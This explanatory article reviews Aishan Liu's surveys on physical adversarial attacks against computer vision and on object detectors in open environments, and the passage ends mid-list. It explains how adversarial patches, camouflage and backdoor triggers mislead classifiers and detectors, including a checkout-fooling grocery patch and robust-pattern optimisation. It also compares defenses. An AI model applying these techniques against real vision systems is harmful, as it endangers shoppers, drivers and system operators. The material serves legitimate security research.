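# Aishan Liu's surveys of physical adversarial examples and of object detection in open environments

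## Aishan Liu, the two surveys and the terms they use

Aishan Liu is a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing who works on the safety and security of AI. Liu coauthored two surveys (papers that collect and classify earlier research) on how computer vision fails outside the laboratory. Computer vision is software that interprets images, and most of it now consists of deep neural networks, models that learn from large sets of labeled examples. A network that scores well on its test images can still fail on a road or in a shop, either because somebody tampers with what reaches the camera or because the surroundings differ from the training images. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers tampering and reviews more than 100 studies of attacks that exist as objects, lights or sounds. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, which Siyuan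 Liang and colleagues posted in March 2024, deals mainly with changing surroundings but also covers deliberate attacks.

### Liu's career and part in the surveys

Liu is an associate professor in Beihang University's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment and earned all three degrees at Beihang, finishing the doctorate in 2021 under Wei Li and Xianglong Liu. During those studies, Liu interned at Tencent's AI Lab in 2019 and visited Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney in 2020 and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. Liu's stated interests include adversarial examples, backdoor attacks, interpretability and fairness testing, and Liu has published attacks and defenses as well as surveys. Liu also lists a 2025 Chinese textbook, *Introduction to AI Security*, in *Selected Publications*, written with Yuanfang Guo, Jiakai Wang, Xianglong Liu, Yunhong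 Wang and Dacheng Tao. Four of the five coauthors also worked on one of the surveys.

| Paper | First author | Last author | Authors between them, in order | Aishan Liu's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical survey, November 2023 | Jiakai Wang | Xianglong Liu | Donghua Wang, Jin Hu, Siyang Wu, Tingsong Jiang, Wen Yao, Aishan Liu | Seventh of eight |
| Physical survey, revised 2024 | Jiakai Wang | Jiantao Zhou | Xianglong Liu, Jin Hu, Donghua Wang, Siyang Wu, Tingsong Jiang, Yuanfang Guo, Aishan Liu | Eighth of nine |
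| Detector survey, March 2024 | Siyuan Liang | Dacheng Tao | Wei Wang, Ruoyu Chen, Aishan Liu, Boxi Wu, Ee-Chien Chang, Xiaochun Cao | Fourth of eight |

The first version of the physical survey marks Xianglong Liu's name with an asterisk, which usually indicates the corresponding author. By convention in computer science, the first author did most of the work and the last often leads the group. A middle position shows little about what an author wrote, so each survey's claims belong to all its authors.

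Neither survey seems to have been published in a journal. dblp, a bibliographic database for computer science, lists the detector survey in its entry *Aishan Liu* only as a preprint, a paper that its authors post without waiting for a journal. Another bibliography, *Siyuan Liang*, which includes papers as late as April 2026, also lists it only as a preprint. The evidence for the physical survey is weaker. Jiakai Wang lists it as a 2023 preprint on a personal page whose latest news dates from March 2025. The first version contains the words "received April 19, 2021", but these are filler text from the publisher's template, not evidence of an earlier submission.

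Liu's list of selected publications leaves out both surveys. Every entry on it has a journal, conference or publisher, so they may be missing only because they are preprints. The list includes two other surveys, both in Chinese. One, from 2024, covers jailbreaks of large language models (prompts that get a model past its safety rules). The other, from 2022, covers attacks and defenses in deep reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

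### Adversarial examples and the phone-camera experiment

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues trace the idea in computer vision to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and others, and their statement of the digital definition is short. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *F* a model that labels *x* correctly. The attacker adds a perturbation *δ*, an array of small changes to the pixel values, and obtains *x′* = *x* + *δ*. The new image is an adversarial example if

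*F*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*.

The expression ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the perturbation, and *ε* is the bound it must stay under. Researchers often measure size as the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 16 lets each value change by about 6 percent of the range. The bound is meant to keep people from noticing the change, but it only roughly captures what they notice because it treats a change on a blank wall the same as one hidden in foliage. The perturbation causes far more errors than much larger random noise because the attacker chooses the direction of each small change to mislead the model.

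All this assumes that the attacker can feed the altered file directly to the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which shares its main title with the later survey. They printed clean and altered versions of the same pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to crop out the pictures, and passed them to Inception v3, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They took the photographs in ordinary indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and didn't closely control angle or distance.

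Each run used 102 pictures drawn at random. Kurakin and colleagues compared three ways of computing the perturbation: a "fast" method that takes a single step, a basic iterative method that takes many small ones, and an iterative method that pushes the classifier toward the category it rates least likely. The table gives their results at a bound of 16. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier's top prediction was correct.

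| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images hardly weakened the fast method's attack. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker could expect the classifier to get about two thirds of the pictures wrong. The classifier also mislabeled a fifth of the clean photos, so the perturbation itself accounts for about 43 percentage points of that error rate.

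Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the methods. The least-likely-class attack was close to perfect on digital files but the weakest of the three on photographed prints. The destruction rate in the last column measures this loss. Of the pictures that the classifier labeled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, it is the share that the classifier labeled correctly again after the altered version was printed and photographed.

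The team also tested pictures that an attacker might choose, those on which the digital attack had already worked and the classifier had put at least 80 percent confidence in its wrong answer. With these pictures, the destruction rate fell to 5.1 percent for the fast method but rose to 60.0 and 87.5 percent for the two iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods reach high confidence through very fine arrangements of pixels, which the camera fails to preserve. A separate test on 1,000 images, using simulated changes instead of a real printer and camera, is consistent with this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, while blur, noise and image compression, which remove fine detail, undid up to 80 or 90 percent of the iterative ones.

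This loss of strength is an early measurement of the digital-physical gap, which the physical survey treats as its central problem. The survey splits the gap into a manufacturing process, which turns a digital pattern into something physical, and a re-sampling process, in which a sensor records it. It redefines an adversarial example to include both processes.

Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their images for the printer or the camera, and they treated their results as a lower bound on what a specialized attack could achieve. That seems right for flat prints seen from the front in a well-lit room. The experiment did not test steep angles, long distances or weather, all of which affect how a camera sees a road sign.

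The measurements also assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access but may still send inputs to the model and observe its answers, or design the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Transferability is an attack's ability to mislead models other than the one it was designed on. The team showed several of their prints to a separate image-recognition app on a phone, and the app's labels changed from right to wrong. This test shows that a black-box attack through a camera is possible, but not how often it would work, because the team reported no success rate.

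In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes before the model is in use. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data or changes the model's parameters so that the model responds to a trigger, such as a small colored square. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An adversarial example, by contrast, requires no access to training because it exploits weaknesses already present in a model trained without tampering.

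### What an object detector does and how researchers score it

The classifier in the phone experiment gave one label to a whole picture. An object detector has to find every object of interest, draw a box around each one, and give it a class label and a confidence score. That gives it more ways to fail. It can miss a pedestrian, label the pedestrian as a traffic cone, draw the box in the wrong place, or report a pedestrian where there is none.

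Liang and colleagues describe a detector as four connected parts. The backbone is a large network, usually already trained on a big image collection, that turns pixels into features, which are numerical descriptions of edges, textures and shapes. The bottleneck, which most other researchers call the neck, combines features from different levels of the backbone so that the detector can handle near and distant objects in the same image. The classification head uses the combined features to assign the class, and the regression head uses them to predict the coordinates of the box. If fog or an attacker's pattern distorts the backbone's features, the error passes to the bottleneck and both heads.

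To score a detector, researchers need a rule for when a predicted box is good enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels on each side and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. This counts as a hit under a common threshold of 0.5 but a miss under a stricter threshold of 0.75.

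The standard summary score, mean average precision (mAP), builds on that rule. For one class, say cyclists, the evaluator sorts all the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. Precision at any point is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real cyclists found so far. Going further down the list raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for cyclists. The mAP is the mean over all classes, and the best possible score is 100 percent. Some benchmarks fix the IoU threshold at 0.5 and others average over a range of stricter ones, so mAPs from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. Averaging can also hide a serious failure, such as very poor detection of one rare class.

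The two surveys use "robustness" for nearly opposite things. Wang and colleagues use it for how well an attack keeps working when light, angle or distance changes, while Liang and colleagues use it for how well a detector keeps working under malicious inputs. The two meanings need separate names because greater robustness hurts the defender in the first sense and helps in the second.

Ordinary scoring with mAP rests on the closed-set assumption that every class the detector meets in use was among its training classes. Most evaluations also assume that the test images come from the same kind of source as the training images. A detector trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no label for a deer. If it ignores a deer, its mAP does not suffer, because the evaluator's list of true boxes contains no deer either. If it reports the deer as a cyclist, the score counts one false alarm.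 In both cases, the evaluator cannot tell from the score that the detector has met something new, which may be what matters most for a car on a country road. Liang and colleagues start from detectors that already work well under the closed-set assumption and ask what happens when the data, the task or both change. They organize their survey around the four challenges that result.

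## How the survey of physical attacks defines and classifies them

In nearly every attack that Wang and colleagues review, software first adjusts a digital pattern until it misleads a model. They argue that the next two steps, manufacturing and re-sampling, set physical attacks apart and cause the digital-physical gap. They base their definition and most of their attack classes on these steps.

### Four sources of loss

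A pattern can lose strength in both manufacturing and re-sampling, and Wang and colleagues name two causes for each. In manufacturing, the causes are the technique and the carrier, which is the material that holds the pattern. A high-resolution printer preserves more detail than a low-resolution one, and smooth art paper takes ink better than rougher paper. In re-sampling, the causes are the environment, which includes light, weather, angle and distance, and the quality of the sampler, the survey's word for a camera, microphone or other sensor. Wang and colleagues expect a Canon camera with 30.4 million pixels to preserve a pattern better than one with 24.2 million. They give no measurements, and the difference is probably small, because many image classifiers shrink a photo to well under a million pixels before processing it.

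An example with invented numbers shows how the losses combine. Suppose a classifier stops recognizing a stop sign once its score for the correct label drops by 0.30. A pattern added to the image file lowers the score by 0.60. The printed version keeps 80 percent of that effect, or 0.48. On a clear day, the camera preserves 75 percent of what is left, so the score drops by 0.36 and the attack succeeds. In rain, the camera preserves only 40 percent, so the score drops by about 0.19 and the attack fails. Real losses don't follow fixed percentages. In the phone-camera experiment by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, the losses depended heavily on how the attacker had computed the pattern.

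### The definition and its gaps

Wang and colleagues write the two steps as functions. In slightly simplified notation, a physical adversarial example is an input

*x′* = *x* + *R*(*M*(*δ*), *c*), with *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and *N*(*x′*) < *ε*.

As in the digital definition, *x* is the clean image, *y* its label, *F* the model and *δ* the attacker's pattern. *M* stands for manufacturing and *R* for re-sampling under a condition *c*, such as a rainy evening with the camera ten meters away. There are infinitely many possible conditions. *N* measures how suspicious the result looks to people and must stay under the limit *ε*. (In the survey, *N* is written as a norm sign with the Hebrew letter aleph.) In the invented example, *M* reduces the effect from 0.60 to 0.48, and *R* reduces it to 0.36 or 0.19, depending on *c*.

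The last condition is looser than its digital counterpart, because a camera can fail to capture very small changes. Physical attackers therefore use patterns that people can see but may not find odd, such as a sticker on a piece of fruit. Wang and colleagues give no formula for *N*, so two researchers could disagree about whether a sticker meets the definition. A 2023 benchmark that Liu coauthored is a step toward a common measure, with human ratings of how natural different attacks look and a network that predicts such ratings.

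The plus sign in the formula suits light and sound, which add to what is already there. A sticker covers what is beneath it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, used a more exact formula for a printed patch on groceries:

*x′* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *δ*.

The mask *m* is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The patch's pixels replace the product's pixels.

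The survey's formula also leaves the clean image *x* outside the re-sampling function, although a camera records the object and the pattern together and rain affects both. An earlier definition, in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), avoids this problem by passing the whole painted object through a renderer, software that computes what a camera would see under condition *c*. The survey's definition adds a separate manufacturing step.

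More seriously, the definition requires an attack to succeed under only one condition. The invented stop sign qualifies even though it fails in rain, and so would a pattern that worked in one photo out of a thousand. To compare attacks, researchers need a success rate over a stated range of conditions.

### Optimizing for many conditions

An attacker can't control conditions such as the weather, but can design a pattern to work in many of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method for this, expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations, such as rotations, brightness changes and camera noise. The software repeatedly draws random transformations from that range and adjusts the pattern to work well on average.

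Suppose that a second pattern lowers the stop sign's score by only 0.50 on the file and 0.40 after printing, but that the camera preserves 85 percent of the printed pattern's effect on a clear day and 80 percent in rain. The drops are then 0.34 and 0.32, so the pattern succeeds in both conditions. The method would select it over the first pattern because its average drop is 0.33 rather than 0.28. But the method would select a third pattern with drops of 0.58 and 0.10 over both, because its average is 0.34, even though it fails in rain. Wang and colleagues mention a later method that optimizes for an approximate worst case instead of the average.

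In their original formula, Athalye and colleagues look for the altered object *x′* that maximizes

E[log *P*(*z* | *t*(*x′*))] − *λ* E[*d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))].

Here *t* is a transformation drawn from the chosen range, and E is the average over such draws. The first term increases with the probability *P* of the wrong label *z* that the attacker wants. The second term penalizes the distance *d* between the altered and original objects as the classifier would receive them, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

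As the formula for this method, Wang and colleagues print only

*δ* = E[*d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))].

This is the distance from the second term. Without the first term, nothing in the formula pushes the classifier toward an error, and an attacker could bring the distance to zero by leaving the object unaltered. The symbol is also confusing because *δ* means the perturbation elsewhere in the survey. Donghua Wang, Yao and colleagues had already printed the same formula in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), explaining that it limits the distance between the two inputs. Donghua Wang and Tingsong Jiang worked on both surveys, which may be how it carried over. The mistake doesn't affect the classification, but readers who want the method itself can find the correct formula in Athalye and colleagues' paper.

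Athalye and colleagues tested the method by 3D-printing a turtle with a texture designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, then photographing it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled as one in 59 of 100 photos. The survey's definition does not include a success rate of this kind. Athalye and colleagues also say that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change.

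Liu's team used the same idea for the grocery patch and measured its effect in digital tests, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Designing the patch with distorted images lowered the classifier's accuracy from 30.70 to 22.26 percent. Designing it with rotated images lowered accuracy only slightly, from 13.01 to 11.98 percent.

### Six attributes of an attack

Wang and colleagues describe physical attacks by six attributes in three groups. The basic attributes, naturalness and aggressiveness, come from the original idea of an adversarial example, which should not alarm people and should make the model fail. The core attributes, complexity and attack robustness, are specific to physical attacks. Complexity is how hard the example is to make, and it is the only one of the six attributes that an attacker wants to keep low.

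Wang and colleagues call the remaining group "epitaxial", a term for crystal layers that grow on top of another crystal. It contains transferability to other models and generalization to other objects and classes. Both also matter for digital attacks, but a physical attacker is less likely to know which model processes the camera's images or which objects the camera will capture.

Improving one attribute can weaken another. When Wang, Liu and colleagues designed a car camouflage and gave more weight to a natural look, the camouflage stayed closer to the original picture but caused fewer misclassifications. In a crowdsourced study with 106 participants, the version they chose scored 60.4 percent for naturalness, compared with 43.4 percent for the best of three earlier methods.

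Wang and colleagues don't use their list of attributes consistently. In the section on open challenges, they again count six but replace complexity and robustness with "re-sampled noises" and "re-sampler quality". Those are sources of loss, such as a cheap camera, rather than properties of an attack. The second list may be left over from an earlier draft. Later in the survey, they also widen generalization to include new environmental conditions, which attack robustness already covers.

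### The attack classes and Liu's place in them

The survey's attack classes follow the two physical steps, with a third group for studies that concentrate on particular attributes.

| Basis | Class | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Touchable, 2D | Printed eyeglass frames, stickers on road signs |
| Manufacturing | Touchable, 3D | Clothing, vehicle camouflage, objects with unusual shapes |
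| Manufacturing | Untouchable | Projected images, laser beams, shadows |
| Re-sampling | Environment-oriented | Patches designed for changing weather, sounds designed for a room's echo |
| Re-sampling | Sampler-oriented | Patterns designed for many camera angles, stickers on a camera lens |
| Attributes | Natural | Patches that resemble flowers, rust or dirt |
| Attributes | Transferable | Camouflage designed to mislead several models |
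| Attributes | Generalized | One patch for many kinds of products |

Liu's grocery patch belongs to the last class. It targets automatic checkouts, which identify products from camera images. Groceries often carry stickers, so one more may not look odd. Liu and colleagues designed a single patch to work on almost any product, starting from textures in images that were already hard to classify. The patch covered about 0.4 percent of the image. In digital tests on a collection of 200 grocery products, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.42 percent, compared with 19.78 percent for the best of three earlier methods. When the team designed a patch using only half of the products and tested it on unseen ones, accuracy was 7.23 percent, which is strong evidence that the method generalizes to new products. The patch's effect varied more across models. Accuracy was 22.24 percent on a close relative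 of the original model but 73.72 percent on an older design, VGG-16, almost the same as with an earlier patch.

To test the attack physically, Liu and colleagues photographed four products from five angles and four distances, with and without a printed copy of the patch. They used image recognition on two Chinese shopping platforms as a stand-in for a real checkout. With the patch, accuracy fell from 100 to 56.25 percent on Taobao and from 95 to 55 percent on JD, even though they had not designed the attack for either platform. They report no photos with a plain sticker, so part of the drop could come from covering some of the product.

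In the appendix, Wang and colleagues list this patch only as a generalized attack, although it is also a touchable 2D attack because it is a printed sticker. Its design accounts for different camera angles, as sampler-oriented attacks do.

Liu's other attacks fall into several of the survey's classes. The car camouflage is both a touchable 3D attack and a transferable one. When Wang, Liu and colleagues printed it and stuck it on a toy car, it lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 12 to 26 percentage points. A 2023 attack on X-ray security screening uses objects with specially designed shapes, because X-ray images preserve little color or texture. The survey's natural class includes Liu's 2019 method for generating less conspicuous patches and the naturalness benchmark, although the benchmark measures attacks and is not one itself.

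Many other papers appear in two or three classes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most studies tackle several problems at once. Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle is both a touchable 3D attack and a sampler-oriented one. Its design also allowed for the 3D printer's color errors, so expectation over transformation can address losses from manufacturing as well as from the camera. The classes would work better as tags, so that one paper could have several.

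Some boundaries are also unclear. Wang and colleagues say in the main text that untouchable attacks use light, but in the appendix they add attacks that use sound. They count a colored transparent sheet in front of a camera as untouchable, though it can be touched, and classify similar stickers on a lens as sampler-oriented. Two of their environment-oriented attacks manipulate network traffic and power-grid data and involve no physical pattern.

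### Defenses

Wang and colleagues classify defenses by what the defender changes rather than by workflow. They explain that defenses against digital and physical attacks differ little technically. Data-end defenses deal with the input, and model-end defenses change the model.

Data-end defenses include detecting, denoising and prompting. Detecting methods look for signs of an attack so that the system can reject the input or ignore part of it. One gives an object detector an extra class called "patch". Denoising removes or weakens the pattern, for example by smoothing areas with unusually abrupt changes. Some methods do both, finding a patch and then blanking it out. Athalye and colleagues point out that if a defense only transforms the input at random, an attacker can include those transformations when designing the pattern.

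Prompting adds a helpful pattern instead of removing a harmful one. Liu worked on "defensive patches" (2022), which are placed on an object in advance to help a model recognize it. Wang and colleagues report that these patches help against both adversarial patches and ordinary image corruption. The defender must control the object, so a road authority could use the patches on its own signs but not on debris on the road.

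On the model side, adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Model modification changes the network's structure. One method adds a filter that removes fine detail after the first layer, and another limits each feature to a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit, such as a patch of a certain size, can change the model's answer. It doesn't cover attacks outside that limit, such as light projected over a whole object. Wang and colleagues cite several of Liu's papers here, including a 2021 training method that propagates adversarial noise through the network and a 2023 study of how a network's architecture affects its resistance to attacks.

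### How other surveys organize the field

Donghua Wang and colleagues reviewed 69 papers and sorted attacks by what the attacker knows about the model, whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and which vision task is the target. They also distinguished patches, camouflage textures and light, and separated attacks that alter the object from those that don't. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) is a survey whose revised version covers work from 2015 to 2025. It classifies attacks by task, physical form and method, and defenses by whether they act before, inside or after the model. Both schemes make it easier to see which systems are at risk and how much access an attacker needs. The survey that Liu coauthored has no classes for white-box and black-box attacks, which is a drawback for anyone assessing a threat.

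The workflow is more useful for explaining why an attack fails. Donghua Wang and colleagues had already described losses from printers, devices and the environment, but they did not organize the field around them. Separating the steps also shows which measurements are missing. For Liu's grocery patch, accuracy was 5.42 percent in the digital test and 56.25 percent on Taobao, but the model, the products and the physical steps all changed between the tests. To measure how much printing and photography weakened the patch, the team would also have had to submit digitally patched photos of the same products to Taobao.

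## How the detector survey divides the open environment into four challenges

In *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, Liang and colleagues sort the problems a detector faces after training along two axes. The horizontal axis is change in the data (the images that reach the detector), and the vertical axis is change in the target (what the detector has to find in them). They call the four quadrants the out-of-domain, out-of-category, robust learning and incremental learning challenges.

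A self-driving car could face all four challenges. Suppose its developers trained the detector on clear-weather city images with labels for cars, cyclists, pedestrians and road signs. In fog, familiar objects look different (out-of-domain). A six-wheeled delivery robot, absent from the training images, crosses the street (out-of-category). Someone has stuck an adversarial patch on a stop sign (robust learning). Later, the developers want to add delivery robots as a class while still detecting the old ones (incremental learning).

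Liang and colleagues use one training objective as a template for all four. The software adjusts the detector to minimize

Σ (classification loss + localization loss) + *λ* · open loss.

The sum runs over the training images. The classification loss penalizes wrong classes, and the localization loss penalizes badly placed boxes. These two losses alone give ordinary closed-set training. The open loss adds a penalty that depends on the challenge, and *λ* sets its weight.

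### Fog: familiar classes in new conditions

In the out-of-domain challenge, the images in use have a different distribution from the training images, but the correct answer for a given image stays the same. A cyclist in fog is still a cyclist. Let *X*₁ be the training images and *X*₂ the foggy ones. In simplified notation,

open loss = DIS[*f*(*T*(*X*₁)), *f*(*X*₂)].

Here *f* gives the detector's features, *T* is an optional alteration of the training images, and DIS measures how far apart the two sets of features are. A small value means the detector represents clear and foggy streets similarly. A useless detector that produced the same features for every image would also score zero, so training needs the other two losses too.

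One difficulty is that the foggy images usually have no labels, so nothing shows the software which blurred region to match with the cyclists it has learned to detect. Detectors also have several stages and two heads, which makes it hard to design one adaptation module that suits them all.

Liang and colleagues divide the solutions by the part of the formula they change:

- Data manipulation changes the training images, for example by redrawing clear scenes in the style of foggy ones.
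- Feature learning changes what happens inside the network. In its most common form, a second network tries to tell from the features whether an image was clear or foggy, and the detector learns features that make this impossible. Researchers call this adversarial learning, although no attacker is involved.
- Optimization strategies change the training procedure. In self-training, the detector labels the foggy images itself and then trains on those "pseudo-labels". In mean-teacher methods, a slowly updated copy of the detector guides the one in training.

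The survey's benchmarks, which date from early 2024, show large gains in mAP from adaptation.

| Training images → test images | No adaptation | Best listed method | Trained on labeled test-type images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear city → foggy city | 23.4 | 51.9 | 41.5 |
| Video game → real city | 34.6 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| European streets → US streets | 23.4 | 33.6 | 43.3 |
| Photographs → clip art | 27.8 | 49.3 | 59.3 |

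Oddly, the best adapted detector beats one trained on labeled foggy images by ten points. This may be partly because software added the fog to the clear images, so an adapted detector can learn from labeled clear versions of much the same scenes. The rows may also come from experiments with different settings, since Liang and colleagues write both that they took the results from the original papers and that they ran every method with its original code. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, and none of these fog scores measures how a detector would do in real fog.

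CMT, which Cao, Joshi and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Mean Teacher for Domain Adaptive Object Detectors* (2023), has the best fog result. It adds to existing mean-teacher methods by using pseudo-labels to group objects by class and training the detector to give objects of the same class similar features. In the survey's table, it is one point ahead of AT, which combines a mean teacher with adversarial learning. Liang and colleagues conclude that feature learning, especially the adversarial kind, tends to work best, but both of their top fog methods depend on a mean teacher. Adaptation can also make results worse, as when DA-Faster, an early adversarial method, lowered the clip-art score from 27.8 to 19.8.

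### The delivery robot: classes absent from training

In the out-of-category challenge, the distribution of classes differs between training and use, and the training labels include only the old classes. One part of the open loss penalizes the detector for failing to recognize objects of new classes, and the other penalizes a mismatch between image features and auxiliary information, such as a text description.

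Developers can't compute the first part during training because they have no labeled examples of a class they don't know about, so each family of solutions uses a substitute for it.

Discriminant methods aim only to mark an object as unknown. One method runs the detector many times with random parts of the network switched off and treats unstable outputs as a sign of an unknown object. Another, VOS, creates artificial outliers from the features of known classes and trains the detector to separate them from real objects. A car that detects an unknown object can at least slow down. Liang and colleagues write in one place that a detector should recognize unknown objects as background, but that would make the car ignore the robot.

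Side-information methods, also called zero-shot detection, use attributes or text to try to name the new class. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, researchers often train on 48 classes and test on 17 others. The zero-shot methods in the survey score between 0.5 and 13.4 mAP on those 17. Scores often fall when the detector has to detect old and new classes together, as it would on a road. ContrastZSD, for example, drops from 12.5 to 6.3 mAP.

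Arbitrary-information methods use models trained on huge numbers of captioned images. The best known is CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and gives matching pairs similar lists. In open-vocabulary detection, a detector can compare a region of a street image with the phrase "delivery robot" even if nobody drew a box around one for training. But CLIP is less reliable on small regions because it learned from whole images.

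*CORA* (2023) addresses this weakness in two ways. It adds learned adjustments, called region prompts, to CLIP's features for each region before comparing them with class names. It also assigns each candidate box a possible class before refining the box's position. In the survey, CORA scores 43.1 on the 17 unknown COCO classes, compared with 22.8 for OVR-CNN, an early open-vocabulary method from 2021.

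Better methods account for only part of that rise. With a smaller CLIP backbone, CORA scores only about 35. Its score on the known classes also rises from about 35 to 60.9 between the two rows, which seems too much for a change of backbone alone. The higher row may be CORA+, a variant in the CORA paper that uses extra data.

"Unknown" here means only that the detector's training data contains no boxes for these classes. They are everyday objects, and CLIP's training data almost certainly includes captioned images of them. The benchmark measures how well a detector can use what CLIP learned from those images, so it probably overstates how well a car's detector would recognize a vehicle that has just come onto the market.

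### The tampered sign: robustness and its cost

The robust learning challenge covers malicious data. In the survey's formal condition, the images have a different distribution from the training images, and the relation between images and labels may differ too. The open loss is the usual detection loss computed on attacked images:

open loss = detection loss[*f*(*g*(*d*(*X*₁ + *δ*))), *Y*].

The attacker's pattern is *δ*, the correct labels are *Y*, and *d* and *g* are optional steps that clean the image or add a defensive module.

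Liang and colleagues name three difficulties: attacks are diverse and keep changing, backdoors are hard to notice, and defenses reduce accuracy and add computing time. They describe several backdoor attacks on detectors, including ones that make detectors miss objects, but leave out backdoor defenses because most were designed for classifiers. Their solutions therefore cover only adversarial examples.

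The solutions fall into two families, adversarial training and robust inference. Robust inference mostly leaves training unchanged and removes or blocks the pattern when the detector receives an image. The table shows the survey's results for adversarial training with SSD, a fast detector that finds and classifies objects in a single pass. VOC is an older image collection with 20 object classes. The attacked scores show the range across three attacks, one aimed at classification, one at box positions and one at all the objects in the image together.

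| Detector | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD without defense | 77.5 | 1.2–4.5 | 42.0 | 0.1–1.8 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 18.2–31.9 | 24.2 | 7.7–13.4 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 19.9–36.7 | 23.7 | 9.2–15.5 |
| RobustDet | 74.8 | 45.9–49.1 | 36.0 | 19.0–20.0 |
| AIAD | 77.2 | 47.9–51.1 | 37.7 | 19.7–20.3 |

The earlier methods, MTD and CWAT, lose more than 25 points on clean VOC images and still do poorly under attack. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), Dong and colleagues attribute this trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness mainly to a conflict in training, in which changes that help with attacked images interfere with learning from clean ones.

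Their solution, RobustDet, first estimates whether an image is adversarial and then uses different filter weights for clean and attacked images. They conclude that RobustDet performs no worse on clean images, but in the survey's figures it loses 2.7 points on VOC and 6 on COCO. AIAD also accounts for the strength of the attack and almost eliminates the loss on VOC. Under attack, its score is still only about two thirds of its clean score on VOC and about half on COCO.

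For adversarial patches, the survey compares robust-inference defenses. Its figures match those in *Segment and Complete* (Jiang Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) to the decimal, so they were probably copied from there. (Jiang Liu, then at Johns Hopkins University, and Aishan Liu are different people.) *Segment and Complete* introduced the SAC defense and tested it on 1,000 COCO images, each with a square patch at a random position.

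| Defense | No patch | Attack ignores the defense (75 / 100 / 125 pixels) | Attack also targets the defense (75 / 100 / 125 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 19.8 / 14.4 / 9.9 | 19.8 / 14.4 / 9.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 23.5 / 18.6 / 13.9 | 23.5 / 18.6 / 13.9 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 39.7 / 37.2 / 33.3 | 22.8 / 18.0 / 13.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.7 / 45.0 / 40.7 | 43.6 / 44.0 / 39.2 |

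Liang and colleagues report only the easier case, in which the attacker ignores the defense. This makes JPEG compression look like a fairly good solution that takes little computation, but it is barely better than no defense against an attacker who accounts for it. The survey also lists the patch sizes for xView, a collection of overhead images, as 75, 100 and 125 pixels, when they were actually 50, 75 and 100.

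SAC finds the patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the detector. One network marks suspicious pixels, and a second step fills in the marked area to a full square in case the network missed part of the patch. Jiang Liu and colleagues also trained the marking network on patches designed to fool it. When the attacker targeted the defense with a 100-pixel patch, the detector scored 18.7 mAP with the marking network alone, 40.5 with the extra training, and 44.0 with the square filled in as well.

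They also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches. The patches made an undefended detector report the attacker's chosen object in 11 photographs (7.97 percent), and SAC cut this to 3 (2.17 percent). These counts are too small for a precise estimate of how well SAC works on physical patches.

### The new class: learning without forgetting

In the incremental learning challenge, the distribution of classes again differs between the original training and later use, but the developers have labels for the new classes. The open loss is the sum of the detection loss on the new images, the detection loss on a small set of old images, and a penalty for moving the detector's parameters too far from their old values.

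The last two terms are meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains only on new material. Developers have to balance stability, which protects the old classes, against plasticity, which lets the detector learn new ones. Detection adds a complication because the old street images may contain unlabeled delivery robots, which the detector will have learned to treat as background.

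Liang and colleagues describe four families of solutions:

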